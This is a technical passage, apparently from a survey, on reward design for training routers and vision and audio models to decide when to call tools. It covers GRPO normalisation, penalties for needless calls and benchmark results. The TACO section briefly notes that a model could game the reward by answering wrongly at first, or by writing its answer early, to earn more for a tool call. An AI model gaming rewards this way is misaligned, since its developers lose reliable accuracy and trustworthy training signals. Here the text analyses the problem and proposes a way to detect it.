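These thresholds apply to the raw rewards, but Chen and colleagues train the router with GRPO, which normally rescales rewards within each group. Suppose there is only one tool and the answering model always responds the same way to the same input. A correct direct answer earns +1, more than any tool call can earn, and a wrong one earns −1, less than any call can earn. Dividing by the standard deviation then removes the size of the gap, as it did with the DeepEyes bonus. Training therefore pushes the router toward the tool whenever the direct answer is wrong,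 even if the tool doesn't help. For questions the router can't tell apart, the threshold becomes 50%, whatever the fix and break rates are. With several tools, the router can still learn which one to prefer, because a tool that fixes the answer earns more than one that doesn't.

A simple change would be to give every direct answer a reward of 0. With the same fix and break rates, the raw threshold would fall to about 12%, and a useless call would no longer earn more than a direct answer. The developer would also have to stop dividing by the standard deviation, as Hou and colleagues did in TAPO.

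### A baseline that cancels out

Tong and colleagues use a simpler reward:

r = (1 if the answer with the chosen tools is right, otherwise 0) − (1 if the answer without tools is right, otherwise 0)

The reward is 1 when a tool call corrects a wrong answer, −1 when it makes a right answer wrong, and 0 when it makes no difference. The second term, the baseline, comes from a single run without tools, so it is the same for every rollout on that question.

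GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes any amount that all the rollouts share. Suppose the router makes six selections for one question, and four lead to a right answer. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 if the baseline was wrong, and 0, 0, 0, 0, −1 and −1 if it was right. The standard deviation is 0.47 in both cases, and the advantages are the same. A reward that ignored the baseline would also produce these advantages.

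*AuTAgent* describes this step inconsistently. Its equations normalise the rewards within the group, but its pseudocode uses the raw reward as the advantage. The table shows both versions for the group of six.

| Result of the selection | Normalised, baseline right or wrong | Raw, baseline right | Raw, baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer (4 rollouts) | +0.71 | 0 | +1 |
| Wrong answer (2 rollouts) | −1.41 | −1 | 0 |

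Subtracting a constant from every reward on a question doesn't change which selections do better than others. Averaged over many samples, it doesn't change the direction of training either, apart from the effects of GRPO's limit on each update. It mainly changes how noisy the updates are. So although the raw version reinforces a selection only when the tools corrected an error, this doesn't make training much more selective.

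Neither version penalises a needless call. Choosing no tool on an easy question earns 0, the same reward that Tong and colleagues argue suppresses tool use there. The reward favours a call whenever it raises expected accuracy, however slightly, so the threshold in the example above is 9%.

Their ablation still found a difference. A router rewarded only for right answers averaged 1.62 tools and scored 51.4% on MMAU test-mini, while the one with the baseline averaged 1.30 tools and scored 54.2%. If both runs had used normalised rewards, the baseline couldn't have caused the difference. It could come from raw rewards in one of the runs or from chance variation between runs.

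A plain outcome reward already compares direct answers with tool-assisted answers when a group contains both. Adding a separate run without tools changes what the model learns only if it changes the relative rewards of the rollouts in a group. AudioRouter's separate run does this because the direct answer affects the reward for calling a tool differently from the reward for answering directly.

### Results on two audio benchmarks

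Chen and colleagues trained their routers on about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMAU-Pro, a benchmark related to MMAU. Each router is a Qwen2.5-Omni-7B model that chooses at most one tool. The answering models, R1-AQA and Omni-CLST, had already received extra training in audio reasoning. Tong and colleagues used 2,025 questions and a Qwen2-Audio-7B router that can choose several tools. Both teams also tested on MMAR, which has harder questions and many recordings that mix speech, music and other sounds.

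| System | Answering model | MMAU, no tools | MMAU, with router | MMAR, no tools | MMAR, with router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioRouter | R1-AQA | 66.4% | 67.4% | 51.3% | 51.8% |
| AudioRouter | Omni-CLST | 73.9% | 77.8% | 63.0% | 64.4% |
| AuTAgent | Qwen2-Audio-7B | 50.0% | 54.2% | 35.1% | 41.3% |
| AuTAgent | GPT-4o Audio | 57.4% | 67.2% | 55.0% | 63.0% |

Every average rose, but accuracy fell in some categories. With AudioRouter and R1-AQA, accuracy on MMAU rose for sound and music but fell from 73.7% to 71.2% for speech. With Omni-CLST, accuracy on MMAR's recordings that combine speech, sound and music fell from 56.1% to 55.5%. AuTAgent improved speech accuracy with both answering models, although using all six tools at once had cut Qwen2-Audio's speech accuracy from 44% to 32%.

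Training the router mattered. When Chen and colleagues used an untrained Qwen2.5-Omni as the router for Omni-CLST, accuracy on MMAU was 72.4%, lower than without tools. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the router raised MMAU accuracy to 74.8% but lowered accuracy on MMAR.

Chen and colleagues state that AudioRouter needs 25 to 647 times less data than competing methods, but this comparison counts only the questions used to train the router. The answering models had already learned from much larger sets. R1-AQA, for example, was trained on about 38,000 questions.

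AuTAgent's router learned to use tools often rather than sparingly. It chose no tool 41 times, compared with 234 times for an untrained model that could read descriptions of the tools, and it called the tempo tool 570 times, compared with 149. Tempo estimation was the best single tool in the first experiment, where using it on every question scored only two points less than the trained router. Part of what the router learned may be that this tool is a good default.

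A right answer also doesn't prove the model understood the evidence. In an example from *AudioRouter*, the answering model changes a wrong musical genre to the right one after a tool reports a pitch of 1,521 Hz. The model takes this pitch as a sign of a female voice, but it is higher than the top note of the Queen of the Night's famous aria, about 1,400 Hz. The router would still receive the full +5 for this call.

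### What the comparison requires

A second run without tools adds little computation when the answering model is frozen. AuTAgent needs seven answers per question instead of six, and a developer can store the tool-free answer and reuse it. If the answering model is also being trained, a stored answer becomes outdated as the model improves.

A single pair of runs is also noisy evidence of whether a check helped. If an irrelevant tool result makes a model guess again, and each guess is right half the time, the tool will appear to fix the answer in a quarter of cases and break it in another quarter. These errors average out over many questions, but they make training slower and less reliable on small datasets.

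Training requires **known answers** because the reward depends on whether each answer is right. Both audio systems were therefore trained on multiple-choice questions. Chen and colleagues list open-ended questions and longer reasoning as future work. A program can supply the answers for synthetic notes and drawings, but a person has to label the species of a bird in an ordinary photograph.

Freezing the answering model makes it easier to attribute a change in the answer to the tool. But the router then learns only which results this model can use. If the model misreads a correct spectrum, the router learns to avoid spectra, even though the right remedy might be to train the answering model better. What the router learns can still transfer to other answering models. When Tong and colleagues paired GPT-4o Audio with a router trained with Qwen2-Audio, it scored 66.8% on MMAU, almost as high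 as with a router trained for GPT-4o Audio.

### Does the router act on its own initiative?

A user of either system would see measurements that nobody requested, but the model making the perceptual claim doesn't choose them. It receives the results as it would from a fixed program, and it hasn't learned to recognize when its own answer might be wrong.

AuTAgent's router chooses tools before there is an answer to test, so its calls gather evidence for a first answer and are not strictly checks. It also has instructions to choose the "most helpful" tools, which its prompt identifies only by labels such as "type1 (A)". The router has to learn by trial and error what each label is good for, so a new tool would require more training.

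The router would come closer to checking claims if it were given a provisional answer. If the answering model had said A4, for example, the router could learn to choose the pitch tool because the claim is about pitch.

Chen and colleagues also trained a single model to both choose tools and answer. It scored 71.4% on MMAU and 53.4% on MMAR, far below the system with a separate router. But the single model appears to have started from the basic Qwen2.5-Omni, while the router worked with the stronger Omni-CLST. Relative to these starting points, the single model gained 1.9 points on MMAU and 1.3 on MMAR, and the system with the router gained 3.9 and 1.4, so the two approaches helped about equally on MMAR.

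### Paired runs in vision

A vision system used the idea before the audio systems did. In *VisualToolAgent (VisTA)*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a router to select tools for reading charts and geometry diagrams. The reward is 1 for a right answer with tools, −0.5 for a wrong answer if the frozen model was right without tools, and 0 for a wrong answer if it wasn't. Each question therefore has only two possible rewards, and group normalisation removes the baseline here too. With 800 training questions, the router raised a Qwen model's accuracy on ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, from 76.4% to 79.4%. Because the system always follows the path with tools at test time, this result shows that a router can learn which tools to use but doesn't show that it can learn whether to use any.

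Other vision projects train one model that both answers and decides whether to use a tool. They avoid the cancellation by making the reward depend on what the model did with the tool in each rollout.

*Look Less, Reason More* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer each question 16 times. Four attempts require zooming, four forbid it, and the other eight leave the choice to the model. If the answers with required zooming are right more often than those without zooming, the reward for the eight free attempts favours zooming; otherwise, it favours answering directly. The trained model zoomed on 36.0% of test questions on average and scored 74.9%, while Pixel Reasoner zoomed on 65.4% and scored 74.1%. The trained model's score fell to 72.5% when it had to zoom every time and to 72.4% when it never could.

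The comparison uses half the rollouts, although the model also learns from them. With so few attempts, the comparison is often wrong. If zooming makes no difference and every attempt has a 50% chance of being right, the forced zooms will still score higher 36% of the time by luck. Repeating the comparison whenever a question returns in training reduces the harm. The free attempts aren't fully unprompted, because the prompt includes an instruction to consider whether zooming would help.

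Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AdaTooler-V*, measure the benefit before training. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, answers each question eight times with tools and eight times without, which comes to almost five million runs for their 300,000 questions. The difference in accuracy, ΔS, sets the tool reward:

ΔS · exp(−2((n − n_max) / n_max)²)

where n is the number of tool calls and n_max the maximum allowed. The total reward includes 0.6 times this amount. If tools raised the larger model's accuracy by 50 percentage points, a rollout with no calls gets 0.04 and one with the maximum number gets 0.30, whether or not its answer is right.

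The reward therefore encourages many tool calls on questions where tools tend to help, whether or not each call helps. It also assumes that the 7-billion-parameter model in training needs tools on the same questions as the larger model. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was still 69.9%, compared with 67.6% for ordinary GRPO.

*ToolVision* (Mao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead tests the model before training it. The model first answers each question 16 times without tools. If it is right at most eight times, it answers eight more times with tools available. During training, a right answer with successful tool use earns a bonus of 0.5 on questions where tools clearly helped, 0.2 on questions where only one attempt with tools succeeded, and nothing on a sample of questions that the model usually answered correctly without them.

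The results support measuring the benefit of tool use for each question. A bonus of 0.2 on every question gave worse results than the selective bonus on all nine benchmarks, including V*, where accuracy was 77.0% instead of 85.9%. Without any tool bonus, the model stopped calling tools. However, the selective bonus doesn't distinguish a useful call from a useless one on the same question, and Mao and colleagues don't update the measurements as the model learns.

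*AdaVDR* (2026) trains a model to research questions about videos and scores each action individually. An action earns the full reward if, without it, the model can't recover the information it was looking for.

### Comparing answers within one attempt

A model can also answer both before and after the tool call in the same rollout. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to the claim-splitting method of the same name) interrupts the model just before the call to get a short answer, and again after it has reasoned about the result. Each answer scores 1 if right and −1 if wrong, and the first score is subtracted from the second. The result is 2 when a wrong answer becomes right, −2 when a right answer becomes wrong, and 0 when neither happens.

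The first answer can differ between rollouts, so this baseline doesn't cancel. If two rollouts end with the right answer but only one had it before the crop, the one that corrected its answer gets more reward for its tool call. The method also comes closest to rewarding a check in the strict sense, since it compares a provisional claim with the claim the model makes after seeing the evidence. It needs two short answers instead of a second full attempt.

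Rewarding the difference between the two scores also protects against the model raising its reward by writing its answer early. This was possible when Feng and colleagues rewarded the sum instead, and average accuracy on five benchmarks was 67.5%, compared with 72.0% for the full method. On V*, the full method scored 89.6% and took 2.3 seconds per question. PyVision, the most accurate of the other tool-using models in the comparison, scored 88.7% and took 3.6 seconds.

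But a model may also learn to exploit this difference, because it can earn more for a tool call when its first answer is wrong. The reward for a successful call also reinforces the reasoning that led to that wrong answer. Feng and colleagues limit the incentive by giving this reward a weight of only 0.15, compared with 1 for the final answer. Developers could detect the problem by checking whether first answers become less accurate during training while the measured benefit of the tool rises.

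## How can needless checks be discouraged without losing useful ones?

A reward that depends only on whether a tool improved the answer, like AuTAgent's, doesn't discourage needless checks. The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for each call:

reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − λT

where T is the number of calls and λ is the penalty per call. If direct answers are right with probability d and answers after one call with probability t, a call pays on average when t − d is greater than λ, so λ plays the role of c/L, the cost of a check relative to the loss from an error. A λ of 0.2 would discourage a check that raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, while a λ of 0.01 would allow almost any check that helps.

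### Why one penalty is hard to set

Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Act Wisely* that a single reward of this kind fails whether the penalty is large or small. A large penalty suppresses tool calls that the model needs, while a small one has almost no influence because GRPO divides every reward difference in a group by the group's standard deviation, which comes mostly from the difference between right and wrong answers.

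Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a question. Eight answer directly, and 2 of them are right. The other eight make one tool call each, and 7 of them are right. With a penalty of λ = 0.05 per call, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.48. The penalty then affects the scores much less than accuracy does. Dividing the rewards by the standard deviation gives a right answer without a call 0.10 more than a right answer with one, but gives a right answer 2.08 more than a wrong one that used the same number of calls.

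The argument depends on the group containing both right and wrong answers. If all 16 attempts are right and half of them include a tool call, the size of λ cancels out, as the size of the DeepEyes bonus did, and even a tiny penalty pushes the model strongly toward direct answers. This is useful on easy questions, where the calls were needless, but the same thing happens when all 16 attempts are wrong. The direct answers get +1 and the answers with a call get −1, so the model learns to stop using tools on questions it can't yet answer.

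A single penalty is therefore weak in mixed groups and very strong in uniform ones, whatever its size. Software can discard the uniform groups, but then the penalty no longer acts on the easy questions where it would help most.

### Separate scores for accuracy and economy

Yan and colleagues keep the two goals apart until the last step. They call their method Hierarchical Decoupled Policy Optimization (HDPO) and used it to train Metis, a model based on Qwen3-VL-8B that can run code and search for text and images. For each question, HDPO works as follows:

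1. The model makes 16 attempts.
2. The software scores each attempt for accuracy and format, and computes ordinary GRPO advantages over all 16.
3. Each right attempt also gets an economy score of 1/(T + 1), which is 1 with no calls, 1/2 with one call and 1/3 with two.
4. The software computes a second set of advantages from the economy scores, comparing right attempts only with each other. Wrong attempts get an economy advantage of 0, as does everything in a group with fewer than two right answers.
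5. Training combines the two sets with a weight of 1 for accuracy and 0.15 for economy.

Restricting the comparison to right answers matters. If wrong attempts were included as zeros, any right answer would look efficient next to them, no matter how many tool calls it made.

Nine of the 16 attempts in the group described above are correct. Their economy scores are 1 for the two direct answers and 0.5 for the seven that called a tool, with a mean of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.21. The table assumes every attempt has the right format. It adds the weighted advantages, which is equivalent to combining the losses except where GRPO's limit on each update applies.

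| Attempts | Number | Accuracy advantage | Economy advantage | Total at weight 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, right | 2 | +0.88 | +1.87 | +1.16 |
| Direct, wrong | 6 | −1.13 | 0 | −1.13 |
| One call, right | 7 | +0.88 | −0.53 | +0.80 |
| One call, wrong | 1 | −1.13 | 0 | −1.13 |

The direct attempts average −0.56 and the attempts with a call average +0.56, so training makes the call more likely. Without the economy term, the averages would be −0.63 and +0.63. Training on this group would favour direct answers only if the economy weight exceeded 1.3.

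When all 16 attempts are right, the accuracy advantages are zero and only the economy term remains. If half of them called a tool, the direct answers get +0.15 and the others get −0.15. When all the attempts are wrong, both terms are zero, so HDPO doesn't discourage calls on questions the model can't yet answer.

Checks with a modest benefit are more easily discouraged. Suppose the model gets 6 of 8 answers right when it answers directly and 7 of 8 when it calls a tool first. The accuracy term favours the call by 0.32 and the economy term favours answering directly by 0.24, so the call still earns the higher reward. Raising the economy term's weight to 0.20 brings its effect to about 0.32 as well, very slightly more than that of the accuracy term. The model would then begin to drop a check that fixes one answer in eight.

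The results are consistent with this account. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training with different economy weights, where a weight of 0 is ordinary GRPO.

| Training | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | CharXiv, reasoning | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 86.4 | 78.9 | 74.6 | 46.3 | 76.3 |
| Weight 0 | 88.7 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 51.0 | 76.9 |
| Weight 0.10 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 81.0 | 52.7 | 77.4 |
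| Weight 0.15 | 91.1 | 83.5 | 82.0 | 54.1 | 78.0 |
| Weight 0.20 | 87.4 | 82.5 | 80.5 | 51.5 | 77.2 |

Every score is lower at 0.20 than at 0.15, though only the V* score falls below that of ordinary GRPO. The V* score also dips at 0.10 before peaking at 0.15, so some of its movement is probably noise. The gains at 0.15 are harder to dismiss as noise, because the scores on all five tests are higher than with ordinary GRPO.

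Yan and colleagues report that tool use fell from 98% with ordinary GRPO to 2%. Calls made in 2% of attempts on a test can account for at most two percentage points of accuracy, so most of the improvement there must come from better direct answers. Yan and colleagues suggest that needless tool results had been distracting the model, which is plausible because irrelevant results often mislead models in other studies.

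Yan and colleagues also chose training data to discourage needless tool use. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on demonstrations. They removed every candidate question that Qwen3-VL-8B could answer directly in all eight attempts, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro reject demonstrations with pointless operations, such as rotating a picture that was already clear. They also added demonstrations of reasoning without tools. But the model trained with ordinary GRPO had the same data, so the filtering alone doesn't explain the fall to 2%.

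Yan and colleagues also describe an automatic curriculum, in which the model first learns to be right and then to be economical. They argue that early in training, most groups have too few right answers for the economy term to apply. That seems overstated for their data, since they kept only questions that the model sometimes answered correctly. Even if the model is right only one time in eight, a group of 16 contains at least two right answers 61% of the time. The economy term therefore acts from early on, and the demonstrations may be what keeps the model using tools until it uses them accurately.

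Metis still makes some useful tool calls. In one example, asked to compare overlapping curves in one panel of a scientific figure, it writes code to crop and enlarge that panel before answering. The low call rate and high scores don't show how many other useful calls it failed to make.

### Choosing a mode before answering

AutoTool, the model in *Are Tools Always Beneficial?*, begins every response with a marker showing whether it will zoom ("tool mode") or answer directly ("direct mode"). The marker lets the software count how often the model picks each mode and adjust the rewards.

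A right answer earns 0.8 in either mode. A right answer after a proper zoom earns an additional λ_on, and a right direct answer an additional λ_off. A wrong answer after a zoom loses half of λ_on, and a wrong direct answer earns 0. If F is the share of attempts in tool mode across the whole training batch, the two coefficients are

λ_on = 1.2 + 0.5 − F

λ_off = 1.2 − 0.5 + F

The rarer mode therefore gets a higher reward. The table shows how this changes the rewards, and how accurate answers after a zoom must be for tool mode to get a higher average reward than direct answers when direct answers are right 70% of the time.

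| Share in tool mode | Right after a zoom | Wrong after a zoom | Right directly | Accuracy needed after a zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3 | −0.75 | 1.7 | 64% |
| 50% | 2.0 | −0.60 | 2.0 | 77% |
| 80% | 1.7 | −0.45 | 2.3 | 96% |

When the model rarely zooms, zooming earns more reward even if it lowers accuracy by six points, so the model keeps practising it. When the model zooms most of the time, zooming earns more reward only if it improves accuracy by a very large amount. This balancing kept zooming and not zooming near 50% each for the first 60 of 80 training steps. After that, both coefficients stayed at 1.2 and the model could settle on its own mix.

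With those final coefficients, the expected reward is 2.6t − 0.6 for zooming and 2d for answering directly, so zooming pays when

t − d > 0.23(1 − d)

A zoom must remove at least 23% of the errors that direct answers would make. This means it must add about 7 percentage points of accuracy when direct accuracy is 70%, 11.5 points when it is 50%, and 2.3 points when it is 90%.

This rule is strict on hard questions and lenient on easy ones, the reverse of what a penalty for needless checks should be. If the model is always right in both modes, a zoom gets the same reward as a direct answer, so the final reward penalises failed checks but not needless ones. This may be why the share of attempts in tool mode rose slightly once the balancing stopped. The time savings probably come mainly from the earlier steps, when balancing made the model practise answering directly, and from a system prompt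 that explains when zooming is worthwhile. Because of that prompt, AutoTool's zooms aren't strictly unprompted.

AutoTool was still considerably faster than DeepEyes, which was rewarded in training for cropping whenever its answer was right. Both models have 7 billion parameters and learned from the same data. The table shows the total time to complete each test. POPE tests whether a model can tell if an object is in a picture, and the absent objects in its "random" set are chosen at random.

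| Test | DeepEyes | AutoTool | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| V*, object attributes | 2.23 min | 1.68 min | 24.7% |
| V*, relative positions | 1.50 min | 1.07 min | 28.7% |
| HR-Bench 4K | 48.35 min | 31.95 min | 33.9% |
| HR-Bench 8K | 53.45 min | 33.08 min | 38.1% |
| POPE, random | 13.07 min | 7.20 min | 44.9% |

The saving was largest on POPE, where most objects are big enough to recognise without a zoom and AutoTool usually chose direct mode. Accuracy also rose, from 87.4% to 90.1% on V* and from 71.5% to 74.0% on HR-Bench 8K. Training took 35.8 hours instead of 44.9. Adding the same rewards to DeepEyesV2, which can also run code and search the web, cut its time on these high-resolution tests by about a third and slightly raised its scores.

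Forcing the trained model into one mode gives a rough idea of how many useful checks it missed.

| Mode | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's choice | 90.1% | 76.9% | 74.0% |
| Always tool mode | 89.5% | 77.3% | 73.9% |
| Always direct mode | 86.9% | 75.6% | 72.4% |
| Opposite of the model's choice | 85.3% | 75.0% | 71.9% |

When the model chose freely whether to use the tool, it was about as accurate as when it always used tool mode, so it lost little accuracy overall by skipping the tool. Reversing its choices gave the worst results, which shows that its choices were informative about where a zoom helps.

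Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable when a model chooses its mode in advance. One photograph appears to show three dogs, but a small white one is hidden between two others. The question looks easy, so a model that picks its mode from a first impression has no reason to zoom in. AutoTool also can't react to doubts that arise later, because it commits to a mode before it starts to reason.

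Removing the balancing from the start reduced accuracy on V* to 84.3%, because direct mode took over before the model had learned to zoom well. The size of the penalty for a wrong answer after a zoom hardly mattered. V* accuracy was 89.5% with no penalty and 90.1% with a penalty of 0.5 or 0.8.

Changing the base coefficient from 1.2 had a larger effect at the extremes. At 0, the model often announced tool mode and then reasoned in text without zooming, and V* accuracy fell to 84.3%. At 5, the model collapsed into direct mode and scored 83.8%. The arithmetic suggests that, at 5, a model that has stopped zooming and is still bad at it has no incentive to resume. With a base of 1.2, zooming would increase such a model's expected reward even if it were 13 points less accurate than answering directly. With a base of 5, the same adjustment of 0.5 is relatively small, so zooming increases the expected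 reward only if it is more accurate than answering directly.

### Charging for time

Counting calls gives a quick crop the same weight as a slow specialist model. *MetaForge* (Wei, Min and colleagues, 2026) instead bases part of the reward on how long the tools take. Its agent, also based on Qwen3-VL-8B, can call existing tools or write new ones. Among the correct attempts at a question, the one with the least tool time gets 1 extra point, the one with the most gets 0, and the rest fall in between in proportion to their time. Wrong attempts get no extra points.

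The extra point is as large as the reward for a right answer, so losing it is a large penalty. Ignoring the smaller rewards for format and for writing tools, a right direct answer earns 2 points and a right answer with the slowest call earns 1. The slow call therefore raises the expected reward only if it more than doubles accuracy, which is impossible once direct answers are right at least half the time. A right answer with a crop that takes a tenth as long earns 1.9 points, so the crop needs to raise accuracy by only about 4 percentage points when direct accuracy is 70%. The penalty for a call also depends on the other attempts in the group, since one very slow attempt makes all the others fast by comparison.

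Despite this, the latency term seems to have helped. When the model used the tools available in training, its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks was 88.1% with the term and 84.7% without it. With tools it hadn't seen, the figures were 89.0% and 84.5%. Wei and colleagues attribute the gain to fewer redundant steps, each of which could introduce an error.

The kind of tool may explain why such a large penalty didn't suppress useful calls. The training tools included much larger versions of the same vision model, one with 235 billion parameters, and the agent relied mainly on model-based tools. A call to a far stronger model can raise accuracy much more than a crop does. A developer whose only tools are small scripts and crops should be careful about copying the reward.

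The reported times are less impressive than the accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, training tools | Seconds per question | Accuracy, new tools | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 73.8% | 3.75 | 74.2% | 2.17 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 76.5% | 10.22 | 76.8% | 1.82 |
| DeepEyesV2 | 63.9% | 10.11 | 68.1% | 2.44 |
| TikArt-8B | 80.1% | 11.77 | 80.3% | 7.70 |
| MetaForge | 88.1% | 10.99 | 89.0% | 4.97 |

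MetaForge is much more accurate than the other tool-using models but not consistently faster. Wei and colleagues compared the accuracy of the versions with and without the latency term, but not their speed, so it isn't clear how many seconds the term saved. They also point out that the term doesn't account for money or context. This reward penalizes a fast call to a very large model less than a slow script that costs almost nothing to run.

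### Changing the charge with difficulty

A fixed charge is the same for questions that the model always answers correctly and questions it always gets wrong. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Eye*, a different team from the one behind AudioRouter, vary the charge with p, the share of right answers among all attempts at a question. For their model, BEE, using a tool changes the reward by

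0.3 cos(πp) + 0.15

compared with an equally right or wrong answer without it. This is a bonus of 0.45 when every attempt is wrong, zero when two-thirds are right, and a penalty of 0.15 when all are right.

During training, the rate of tool use on easy questions fell from nearly 100% to about 0.2%. On hard questions, it dropped to about 25% and then recovered to 41%. Adding this reward cut the time per question from 2.53 seconds to 1.37 and the cost per thousand questions from $1.05 to $0.72. Because the rest of the system stayed the same, this comparison measures the reward's effect more cleanly than a comparison with another team's model would.

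The scheme has two weaknesses. First, it gives the largest bonus for tool use on questions that the model gets wrong with or without the tool, so it can encourage useless calls there, as AudioRouter's reward does. Second, p includes the attempts that used a tool, so a bonus can become a penalty just because the model uses the tool more often. Suppose direct answers are right 25% of the time and answers with a tool 87.5% of the time. If half of the attempts use the tool, p is 0.56 and tool use gets a bonus. If seven-eighths do, p rises to 0.80 and tool use gets a penalty, although the tool helps as much as before. The reward for accuracy still outweighs the penalty in this case, but it might not for a less helpful tool. Calculating p from the direct attempts alone would avoid this second problem.

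When BEE uses a "tool", it predicts a few tokens that stand for what a processed picture would look like, instead of zooming into the picture itself. This step doesn't process the pixels again, so it can't provide independent evidence against a claim. Skipping the image processing accounts for much of BEE's speed advantage over DeepEyes, which took 8.82 seconds per question. The predicted tokens added little accuracy. A version with the same amount of training that reasoned only in text scored 82.7% on V*, compared with 83.8% for BEE and 76.4% for the untrained model. The reward could work equally well with real crops, but each question would take longer.

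### Hiding the delay

Software can reduce waiting time without reducing the number of checks by running independent checks in parallel. A two-second check and a three-second check then take three seconds in total instead of five. Checks can't run in parallel when one needs the result of another, such as measuring a needle inside a crop that the model hasn't made yet. The model can also start a measurement and, while it runs, write the parts of the answer that don't depend on it.

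Software can also start a likely check before the model requests it. For example, it can measure pitch whenever a user uploads a recording, so that the result is ready if the model needs it. The model then only has to decide whether to use the result. If only a fifth of recordings need the measurement, four of every five measurements are wasted, which is acceptable if the check runs a short script but not if it runs a large specialist model.

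Another option is to answer speculatively: a fast model answers first, and a slower model with tools takes over when that answer looks doubtful. If the fast model takes one second, the slow one takes nine, and 40% of questions need the slow one, the average wait is 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.6 seconds instead of 9. Starting both at the same time and stopping the slow model when it isn't needed shortens the average to 4.2 seconds, but uses more computation. Either way, the system has to recognise doubtful answers. An untrained model's stated confidence is too unreliable for that, because a misreading stated confidently would go to the user unchecked.

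The system can also show its first answer immediately and correct it if a check contradicts it. This works for captioning a photo but not for identifying a mushroom that someone is about to eat, because the user may act before the correction arrives.

The rewards in this section wouldn't teach a model to save time in these ways. HDPO counts two parallel calls as two, and MetaForge adds up the time each tool takes. A reward based on how long the user waits would encourage running checks in parallel, but it would need a separate penalty for the extra computation.

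### Lucky guesses and verified answers

One objection to these rewards is that they can rank a lucky guess above an answer the model has verified. In the group of 16 under HDPO, the two direct attempts that were right got 1.16, while the seven that checked and were right got 0.80. A lucky answer's economy advantage grows as such answers become rarer, from 1.87 when two of the nine right answers are direct to 2.8 when only one is. Rewarding luck in this way seems to teach the habit developers want to remove, which is guessing without checking.

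The objection applies to only some of the four rewards. MetaForge's reward has a worse version of the problem, giving 2 points for the guess and as little as 1 for the verified answer. AutoTool's final reward gives both answers the same score. BEE's reward scores the verified answer higher in this group because fewer than two-thirds of the attempts are right.

Advocates of these rewards can reply that the average over many attempts is what counts, as with a plain outcome reward. Six of the eight direct attempts were wrong and got −1.13, so guessing scored much lower than checking on average.

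This reply is sound when the guesses vary between attempts. It fails when the model always makes the same guess and that guess happens to be right. Suppose a model always says A4 if it doesn't measure, and always finds the right note if it does. On a recording of A4, all 16 attempts are right, so the accuracy term doesn't distinguish guessing from measuring, and the economy term favours guessing. More attempts on that recording would not reveal that the model wasn't hearing the pitch. On a recording of G4, every guess is wrong and every measurement is right, so the accuracy term strongly favours measuring.

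If the model can't tell the two kinds of recording apart beforehand, what it learns depends on how common each kind is. With an economy weight of w, measuring pays under HDPO only if the share of recordings on which the guess is wrong exceeds

w / (1 + w)

which is 13% at the weight of 0.15 used for Metis. If 90% of the training recordings are A4, the model learns to stop measuring, although one answer in ten is then wrong. If the recordings cover many notes equally, it learns to measure. The luck averages out over questions only if the training questions contain the model's typical errors at least as often as real use does. A training set for checks should therefore include many items on which the model's favourite answer is wrong.

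The threshold also treats a check as 13% as bad as an error. If a check costs five cents in tokens and waiting time, this implies that an error costs about 38 cents. That may be reasonable for holiday photos, but it is far too low for a medical scan. Because the weight is fixed during training, the model applies the same tradeoff to both unless the developer varies the weight with the stakes described in the prompt.

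Developers could also limit the problem by applying the economy term only when most direct attempts at a question are right. In the group of 16, where only a quarter were right, the lucky guesses and the verified answers would then both get 0.88. Needless checks on easy questions would still get the full penalty. This wouldn't help with the recordings of A4, where every direct attempt is right, so developers would still need a varied training set.

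## Does training make models better at correcting their own errors?

Most of the trained models described so far score higher with their tools than the models they started from, but this doesn't prove that they got better at correcting errors. Training on thousands of image questions can also improve the first answer, which leaves fewer errors to correct, or teach the model to avoid bad tool calls that turn right answers into wrong ones.

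Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, separated these effects with a method they call MED (Measure-Explain-Diagnose). They trained two models to use crop-and-zoom: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no earlier training with such a tool, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had. They trained both with GRPO on about 15,000 questions, using a plain outcome reward. Every 80 updates, out of 1,600, they tested the current version of each model, called a checkpoint, with and without the tool. The tests were V*, HR-Bench 4K and 8K, and three difficulty levels of VisualProbe, which asks about small targets in large, cluttered photographs.

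### Four ways a tool can change the score

Besides the answers that calls fix or break, some answers change in either direction without a call, because the tool's description changes the prompt.

As before, let q be the share of questions that the model gets wrong without the tool, C_F and C_P the call rates on failed and passed questions, and f and b the fix and break rates of those calls. Let f₀ and b₀ be the corresponding rates when the model has the tool but doesn't call it. The gap G between accuracy with the tool available and accuracy without it is then

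G = q·C_F·f + q(1 − C_F)·f₀ − (1 − q)·C_P·b − (1 − q)(1 − C_P)·b₀

This always holds, because it only counts the answers that changed. The table applies it to 100 questions with invented results.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the tool | 60 | 75 |
| Errors fixed by a call | 8 of 20 | 5 of 16 |
| Errors fixed without a call | 2 of 20 | 1 of 9 |
| Right answers broken by a call | 3 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
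| Right answers broken without a call | 1 of 30 | 0 of 45 |
| Right with the tool available | 66 | 80 |

Before training, the first term is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.08, or 8 questions, and the whole sum is 8 + 2 − 3 − 1 = 6. After training, the sum is 5 + 1 − 1 − 0 = 5. The tool now adds one point less than it did, even though the score with the tool rose by 14 points, because the score without it rose by 15. The fix rate fell from 40% to 31%, while the break rate fell from 10% to 3%.

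### What changed in the two models

The real results look much like this. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks.

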